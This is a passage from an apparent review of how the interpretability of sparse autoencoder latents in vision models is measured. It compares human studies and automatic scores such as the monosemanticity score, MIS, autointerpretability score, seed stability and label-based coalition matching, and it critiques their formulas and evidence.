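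Differences between sparse autoencoders do not seem to explain the results. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network with a different seed and counted a latent as stable if its cosine similarity to some latent in the second dictionary was above 0.5. Keeping only the stable latents changed localizability by at most 3.3 points. DINOv2 had the largest share of stable latents, 83.7%, but the lowest localizability. A latent can therefore reappear in another training run and still be hard for people to understand.

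People were also most confident about DINOv2's latents, although their descriptions of them agreed least and their clicks were least accurate. A researcher who looks through these latents and finds them clear may be overconfident too.

### Which networks have understandable features?

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the networks that go with high interpretability scores. The scores had no statistically significant correlation with performance on ImageNet classification, image segmentation or grouping patches by object, and the researchers conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability.

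Interpretability's correlations with classification and segmentation performance are all negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77, so more capable networks tended to have less interpretable features. Six networks are too few to tell whether there is a real trade-off. Only the correlations with grouping patches by object are close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.12.

The property that predicted interpretability best was locality, meaning how far a latent's activity is concentrated in a small area. For a heatmap x with n pixels, they measured it as

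H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the heatmap has four pixels, H is 1 when only one of them is active, 0.59 when two are equally active and 0 when all four are. Across the six networks, H had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. A latent that fires only on the left bird's beak gives people something definite to point to and name. One that fires faintly over the bird, the branch and the sky leaves them to guess what these have in common.

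Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea in 2023 and found no reliable link between how localised a unit's activity is and how well people predicted it. But Colin and colleagues compared the averages of six networks, while Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units, most of which probably responded to a mixture of things. The tasks also differed, and clicking on an image depends more on location than choosing between two images does. Locality could therefore matter for latents but not for raw units, or it could just be a trait that the networks with better features happen to share.

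Networks whose features matched broad human categories also scored higher. One dataset records which of three pictures people pick as the odd one out. Given a buffalo, a spider and grass, for example, they might pick the grass. The closer a network's features came to these judgements, the higher it scored on localizability, plausibility and agreement, with correlations of about 0.85. Scores were not clearly related to matching people on fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, or to using the same image regions as people.

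This finding is less secure than the one about locality. The researchers compared 11 properties with three scores, and one or two of the 33 correlations should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The correlations with human categories had p-values of 0.03 to 0.04, and they were weaker and not significant on a second collection of broad judgements.

The best evidence that locality matters comes from DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features. It scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability and is also one of the most capable networks in the study. But the two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of locality.

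### Slots, parts and codebook entries

Tests with people are much rarer for the other discovered features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers often omit such tests even for sparse autoencoders in vision. Their own study used a survey to validate an automatic score.

Slots are hard to test because their roles change from image to image, so examples can't teach a person what a given slot means. Codebook entries and part maps keep the same role in every image, so the click task would suit them. Researchers usually score parts against annotated points or outlines instead, and GPT-4 and a simulated person reviewed and corrected the Neural Concept Binder's clusters.

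*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used human participants to test shared concepts found by a slot-like mechanism. The model, BotCL, learns one vector per concept for the whole image collection. Attention locates each concept in an image, and a classifier receives only a score between 0 and 1 for whether each concept is present. Training uses class labels but no concept labels. For each concept, 20 people chose phrases that described it or answered "None of them". The researchers measured how often people found a fitting phrase and how consistent their choices were.

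This tests whether people can name a concept, but participants had more help than in Colin and colleagues' study because they chose from phrases someone else had written. It does not test whether they could predict where the concept appears in a new image.

Wang and colleagues switched off some concepts and inspected the results to see what each one does. When they switched off a concept that covered a yellow head in bird photographs, the images most similar to the original included more birds with black heads. Switching off a concept for feet changed nothing, because most species share that concept. In handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent the absence of a closed circle in a 7, which a person could not mark by clicking on the image. When the researchers switched this concept off, a circle appeared in the upper part of the reconstructed digit.

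In *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025) ran a survey on OCEAN, a classifier that uses slots directly. Two small networks take turns to pick a slot and propose a class for the image. In the main version, they stop when they propose the same class with more than 70% confidence, and the slots they picked serve as the explanation. Participants tried to guess the predicted class from the explanation alone. They also rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), on topics such as how easy the explanation was to interpret and their satisfaction with it.

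The survey compared OCEAN with LIME, Grad-CAM and Gradient SHAP, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence an ordinary classifier. It also included Grad-CAM applied to a slot-based classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses on two collections of artificial scenes, and the average rating.

| Explanation | Multi-dSprites, correct guesses | CLEVR-Hans7, correct guesses | Average rating |
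|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| LIME | 92 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 73 | 96 | 3.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 65 | 100 | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM on slots | 85 | 81 | 3.2 |

The guesses tested only whether people understood whole explanations, and the ratings measured preference. Three of the five methods reached 100% on CLEVR-Hans7, so that dataset could hardly distinguish the methods. The evidence that people understand OCEAN's explanations better therefore comes from Multi-dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. Teoh and colleagues do not report how many people took part, so readers cannot judge how reliable the differences are.

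The survey also did not ask what any single slot stood for. A slot that looks like a clean picture of one object can still be a poor basis for a decision. Teoh and colleagues suspect that their slots mix up colour, size and shape, causing the system to confuse objects of the same shape. On CLEVR-Hans7 test images without the misleading patterns found in the training images, OCEAN was right at most 71% of the time, compared with about 87% for an ordinary classifier that uses slots. Participants still gave an average rating of 4.3 to the statement that OCEAN's explanations would help them identify errors or biases, though the survey did not ask them to find any.

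## Can interpretability be measured without labels or human judges?

Surveys like the one on OCEAN are too expensive to repeat for every feature. The 2023 experiment on 767 units cost at least 12,000 dollars, according to *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024). A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have more than 12,000 latents, so researchers have looked for scores that a computer can calculate alone.

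*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, expresses what a test with people measures as a difference:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Automatic scores do not measure this difference directly. Each relies on some other quantity that ought to rise and fall with it.

### Labels in place of judges

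Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, needs people only to supply the labels. It can then score any number of units, but it doesn't count concepts missing from the labels.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, named a latent from DINOv2 or SigLIP after a COCO object category if that category's masks covered at least half of the latent's activity. In each of three experiments, more than nine in ten latents got no name, and for the median latent the best category covered only 8% to 10% of the activity. People might still understand these latents. COCO's masks outline whole objects such as birds and cars, so a latent for leaves or shadows matches none of them, and a latent for beaks could at best get the name "bird".

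Some methods don't need the labelled images. CLIP-Dissect uses an image-and-text model to choose the best match for a unit from a list of words, and MILAN searches for a free-form description of the regions where the unit is active. Both can offer a best description for any unit, even a unit that nobody could understand, so somebody still has to check whether the description fits.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and the shape of the dictionary

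The cheapest checks use only the SAE and the features it was trained on. Chiaburu and colleagues calculate five of them:

- Reconstruction: R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the average feature. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.
- Density: the share of latents that are active on an average patch. Lower means sparser.
- Coherence: the largest |d_k · d_l| for any two different dictionary vectors of length 1. A value near 1 means that at least two vectors are almost duplicates.
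- Out-of-distribution (OOD) score: 1 minus the cosine similarity between a dictionary vector and the nearest patch feature, averaged over the dictionary. A high value means that the vectors point where no real patch lies.
- Connectivity: the share of pairs of latents that are ever active in the same image.

A low R² shows that the latents don't account for what the network computes, and a coherence near 1 shows that not every latent has its own meaning. A high R² and a low coherence are much weaker evidence that the latents are interpretable. The dictionary of five vectors in the earlier worked example, with latents for stripes, belly, leaf, wing and sky, has a coherence of 0.48. Rotating all five vectors together would leave the coherence unchanged, but the first vector would no longer point in the direction for stripes.

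An SAE can reconstruct well without learning its dictionary. Li trained some SAEs whose dictionary vectors stayed in their random starting directions, so that only the encoder could learn. On one layer of DINOv2, these SAEs still explained 89% of the variance, compared with 95% for ordinary SAEs, but they used 389 active latents per patch instead of 76. Sparsity and reconstruction are therefore more informative together than either is alone. But they measure how efficient a description is, and people may not understand an efficient description. For ordinary units, Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2023 no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit fires and how well people understand it.

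### Do the images that activate a latent look alike?

Other checks look at the images. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced the monosemanticity score (MS), named after the idea that a latent should have one meaning. It works as follows:

1. Record the latent's activation on each of N images and rescale the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result a_n for image n.
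2. Use a separate encoder, here DINOv2, to compute the cosine similarity s_nm between every two images.
3. Average the similarities, giving each pair the weight a_n a_m.

The paper prints the last step as

MS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ_n Σ_{m≠n} a_n a_m s_nm

The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which makes the scores of sparse latents much lower. Suppose a latent fires at full strength on ten almost identical photographs of striped birds and on none of the other 990 images. Only 90 of the 999,000 ordered pairs have any weight, so the printed formula gives about 0.0001. A latent that fires at full strength on 990 unrelated images with an average similarity of 0.1 scores about 0.1. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives about 1 for the bird latent and 0.1 for the other. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00 for SAEs with very sparse latents,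 so they presumably divided by the sum of the weights in their calculations.

To check the score, they showed people two sets of 16 images, each from the top of one latent's range, and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. The majority answer of three people matched MS on 79% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 56% when the two latents' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

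The participants judged only whether the images looked alike, and did not have to predict where a latent fires or name it. A high MS cannot show which feature a latent responds to, because sixteen photographs of birds on branches look alike whether it responds to the beak, the branch or the pale sky. A low MS rules out only that the latent responds to one narrow kind of image. A latent that fires on striped birds, zebras and shirts may detect stripes perfectly, even though its images have little else in common.

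The machine interpretability score (MIS) of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel instead automates the forced-choice test that Borowski and colleagues designed. The computer gets a set E₊ of images that activate a unit strongly, a set E₋ that activate it weakly, and two new images, q₊ and q₋, one from each end of the range. It then has to say which is which. DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people, supplies the average similarity s between each new image and each set:

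Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The MIS is the average of p over 20 such tasks. Zimmermann and colleagues give α as 0.16. Since the similarities lie between −1 and 1, multiplying by 0.16 cannot produce a score above 0.66, yet their most interpretable units average 0.99. The calculation probably divides by 0.16 instead. With Δ₊ = 0.3 and Δ₋ = −0.2, p would then be σ(3.1), or 0.96.

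Of all the automatic scores, the MIS has the best evidence of agreement with people. Its correlation with people's accuracy on the units they had tested in 2023 was 0.80, and noise in the human data would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. A new experiment with 236 participants used the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. Across 835 models and more than 70 million units, the models that classified images better tended to have less interpretable units, the same trend that Colin and colleagues found with people and six networks.

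The MIS depends on people indirectly, because its designers fitted α to human answers on 5% of the annotated units and DreamSim's training included human judgements of similarity. It also shares weaknesses with the test it automates. Participants can succeed by ruling out the wrong photograph, and the MIS can be high for the same reason. If q₊ resembles both sets equally, Δ₊ is 0, but p is still 0.92 if q₋ clearly resembles the weak set, with Δ₋ = −0.4. As in the original test, the new images come only from the extremes of the unit's range. The validation used the units of ordinary networks, so the correlation of 0.80 may not hold for the latents of SAEs.

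*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives other scores of this type, which rate how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they fall into several distinct themes.

### Can a language model predict the activations?

Similar images may share several properties, and similarity alone doesn't show which one matters. A written explanation specifies which one matters, and a computer can test it. This kind of test comes from research on language models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 had GPT-4 predict activations from explanations. Delphi, a later system, made this about 150 times cheaper, partly by changing the prediction task.

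Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the procedure to images:

1. Cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, write a caption for each square.
2. Find the ten images where the latent is most active. Give the language model Gemma the captions of five of them, along with the latent's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what concept they share.
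3. Give Gemma its own explanation and the captions of the other five images and of five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in all 160 squares.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the autointerpretability score (AIS).

When the researchers shuffled the captions among the squares, the average AIS fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions contain. But an incomplete explanation can still score well. Gemma's explanation of one latent in bird photographs, that it responds to green vegetation, scored 0.76. The squares used to write this explanation included one with a leaf and one with a cloudy sky, both with an activation of 6, but the explanation left out the sky.

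The five random images also make the task easier. An explanation that cannot distinguish grass from leaves can still produce a fair correlation by separating grass from random squares of other photographs. Laina and colleagues' participants had the same advantage when the outside image was random.

A low AIS is even less conclusive, because the caption may omit what the latent responds to, such as a faint texture, or Gemma may guess badly. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these causes from a latent that really is hard to interpret. They also scored only the 200 latents with the highest average activation in each SAE, so rare concepts such as herons were probably not tested.

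Their survey compared Gemma with people. The researchers asked 21 participants to explain two latents, one for branches and one for water, and then predict activations on 20 images. They excluded 5 participants who gave vague or missing explanations for both latents. On the 14 images where the latent was active, Gemma's score and the remaining 16 participants' average score had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

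This is weak support, and not only because the interval is wide. The correlation compares images, so it shows that Gemma and people tended to find the same images easy. A useful score has to rank latents, and two latents are too few to test whether this one does. Both latents were also easy to name, and removing people who couldn't explain either one excluded those who found them hardest to understand. Gemma also did better than the participants, scoring 0.66 to their 0.51 on branches and 0.88 to their 0.63 on water. A latent could therefore have a good AIS even if most people would struggle to predict it.

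### Does the same latent appear with another seed?

If a latent reflects something in the network or the images, a second training run with a different seed should find it too. The usual test pairs the latents of the two SAEs one to one, so that the paired dictionary vectors are as similar as possible overall. Li reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on language models and found that many latents had no close counterpart. Fel and colleagues found a similar problem on DINOv2, and their archetypal SAEs seemed to reduce it. Li also reports that Brzozowski and Chung (2026) have since traced the apparent improvement to how these SAEs start training and how researchers measure stability.

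Similar vectors do not guarantee similar latents, because two latents can add the same vector to different patches. Li therefore tested what the latents do. For each latent, Li removed its contribution from one layer of the encoder and ran the remaining layers to get the change in the output, δ. Removing the partner latent in the other SAE gave a second change, δ′. The pair passes if

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

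For example, if the partner produces the same change at half the size, the ratio is 0.25 and the pair just passes. Each setting in the table has five SAEs with different seeds and 128 latents sampled from each. A close pair has a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both its dictionary vectors and its encoder vectors.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
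| Latents active per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Close pairs, of 2,560 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Latents that pass with all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 (8%) | 211 (33%) | 368 (57%) |
| Passes when the second dictionary is random, of 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The controls show that the passes are not due to chance. Besides testing the random dictionaries, Li shuffled the partners among trained latents, and none of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. But the share of latents that reappear depends heavily on the layer and dictionary size, so a single figure for the stability of SAEs would mean little.

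Even among the close pairs at layer 6, 208 of 512 fail. Li's formula for how far the two contributions differ at the layer itself helps to explain why:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two dictionary vectors, ρ measures how closely the two latents' activations match from patch to patch, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.98 and r = 1, the error is 0.14 if ρ is 0.95, but 0.82 if ρ is 0.6. ρ can be low even when c is high, because two latents can both add a "striped" vector while one fires on bellies and the other mostly on wings.

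Splitting does not seem to be the main cause of the failures. When Li replaced the partner with up to eight latents chosen to copy the first one, the number of passing pairs in the half-size setting rose only from 1,790 to 1,795. Li also cites Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that groups of directions reappear across seeds even where single latents do not. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that different runs tile the same curved concept differently.

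It is not safe to treat a latent as a component of the network if it disappears with a new seed. A latent that reappears is not just an accident of one seed, but people may still not understand it, as with DINOv2's latents in the large human study of 2026. Li tried to name the latents, but too few had names to settle whether they keep their meaning across seeds.

### Do the scores agree?

If all these checks measured interpretability, they should mostly rank SAEs in the same order. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on 27 combinations of three types of SAE, three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer) and three image collections (CUB, Caltech101 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet). The types were the standard SAE, which has a sparsity penalty; the top-K SAE; and matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time, subtracting its contribution before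 picking the next. The table shows the average results for each type over its nine combinations.

| Type of SAE | Density | R² | Coherence | MS | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Top-K | 20% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The three types have nearly the same R². The standard type does best on coherence and MS, while matching pursuit does best on the AIS but has the lowest MS. Only three pairs of scores, those among density, coherence and the OOD score, had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction. Of these, only the correlation between density and the OOD score had the expected sign. The published values give a correlation of about −0.33 between MS and the AIS. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to verify that SAEs are interpretable.

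That conclusion is probably right, but these SAEs are not the best evidence for it, because most researchers would not call their activations sparse. Each SAE has 12,288 latents, so about 2,500 are active at a density of 20% and about 6,000 at 50%, to describe patch features of only 384 or 768 numbers.

On all three image collections, the standard SAEs have a coherence of 0.2111 for both encoders with 768 numbers per patch and 0.3146 for DINOv2, which has 384. Training on different features should not give identical values. Among 12,288 random directions, the largest cosine similarity is typically about 0.21 in 768 dimensions and about 0.29 in 384. These dictionaries therefore probably barely changed from a random start that the runs shared. If so, their R² of 0.96 is another example of random directions that reconstruct well, and their low coherence reflects randomness rather than well-separated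 concepts.

The MS values are biased toward latents that fire on more images, because Chiaburu and colleagues use the formula as Pach and colleagues printed it. The printed formula may explain why the densest SAEs have the highest MS and why the values, from 0.0004 to 0.106, are far below the roughly 0.1 to 0.6 of the original paper. It may also explain why DINOv2's raw features had a higher MS than the latents on the bird photographs (0.060 against 0.050) but a lower AIS (0.28 against 0.35).

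### Testing the checks with labels

When two scores disagree, a third standard is needed to show which is wrong. A simple one is to score random units, because a score that is high for meaningless units is not evidence that other units are meaningful. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an example of this problem in language models. A new way of reading a model's weights raised an automatic interpretability score, but it also raised the score for randomly generated weights, so the real improvement was much smaller than it seemed.

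*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) uses labels and random baselines together to test the interpretability checks on image SAEs. It treats a latent as interpretable if it corresponds to an attribute that people have annotated, and measures this in two ways.

The first is matching. For each attribute, such as "striped belly", they look for a small coalition of latents that fires on the images with that attribute and on no others. The F1 score measures the fit:

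F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of images activating the coalition that have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute that activate the coalition. Suppose 100 photographs show striped birds. Latent A fires on 50 of them, latent B fires on the other 50, and neither fires on anything else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. If the coalition counts as active whenever either latent fires, its F1 is 1.0. Scoring latents one at a time would therefore penalise an SAE that has split the concept across latents.

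To build a coalition, the method picks the latent that best fits the attribute, removes the images that latent covers from the target, and picks the best latent for the rest. It stops after three latents or as soon as the F1 score no longer improves. A copy of latent A would also score 0.67 alone, but once the method has chosen A, the copy covers none of the remaining images, so the method picks B. Large dictionaries offer more chances of an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

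A match may still be a coincidence of the collection, as when every striped bird sits on a branch. For the second measure, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one annotated attribute. In bird photographs it changed an attribute such as the pattern of the breast, and in COCO photographs it removed all objects of one kind. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. The perturbation score (TAPAScore) is

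TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

A coalition counts as 1 if any of its latents is active and 0 otherwise. Δ_add is the average change in this value for the added attribute's coalition, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose ten edits turn plain bellies into striped ones. If the "striped" coalition switches on in seven of them and the "plain" coalition switches off in four, the score Δ_add − Δ_rem is 0.7 − (−0.4) = 1.1. The maximum is 2 for the birds but 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove things.

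Klotz and colleagues then calculated these and three existing scores for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations, using CLIP's embeddings of whole images. The feature monosemanticity score (FMS), which comes from work on language models, uses a predictor trained to link latents to labelled attributes. CKNNA measures how well an SAE preserves which images are neighbours in the original embedding.

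| Score | Uses labels | Result for untrained or random units |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition matching | yes | clearly lower than for trained SAEs |
| Perturbation score | yes | close to zero |
| FMS | yes | little change on birds, lower on COCO |
| Monosemanticity score | no | little change |
| CKNNA | no | higher for the untrained SAE, lower for random activations |

Neither of the label-free scores could reliably tell trained SAEs from meaningless ones, and FMS, which uses labels, also failed. Klotz and colleagues note that the monosemanticity scores rate single latents, and that averaging them over a whole SAE goes beyond their original purpose. Images that lie far along a random direction in CLIP's embedding may well resemble one another, so even an untrained latent can have fairly similar top images. This would explain part of the failure without any fault in the scores. The tests did not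 include the MIS, the AIS or agreement across seeds, which may do better.

The scores also conflict when the size of the dictionary changes. Pach and colleagues found that the best latent's MS rose with size, reaching 1.00 when the dictionary had 64 times as many vectors as the features had dimensions. But the highest score among tens of thousands of latents reveals little about the rest. Over all latents, MS rose only until the dictionary reached four times the original size, then declined.

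Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 vectors and found that moderate sizes worked best overall. On birds, the latents of top-K SAEs matched the annotations better as dictionaries grew to 2,048 vectors, but the perturbation score, which measures how reliably latents respond when an attribute is changed in the image, peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching also improved with size, while the perturbation score declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four types of SAE. Choosing a size by matching alone would have led to dictionaries that are too large.

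The "moderate" dictionary sizes here are small. Two types of SAE matched bird attributes best with 512 and 256 vectors, fewer than the 768 or more dimensions of the CLIP embeddings they used. The bird collection has only about 12,000 photographs, so large dictionaries may have had too few examples for each latent. The best size for an SAE trained on millions of patch features could be quite different.

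Even the scores that passed the test with random units do not show that a person would understand a single latent. In the coalition example, someone who looks at latent A's top images would see striped birds and name the latent "striped". They would then expect latent A to fire on the 50 birds that only latent B covers, and would be wrong about all 50.
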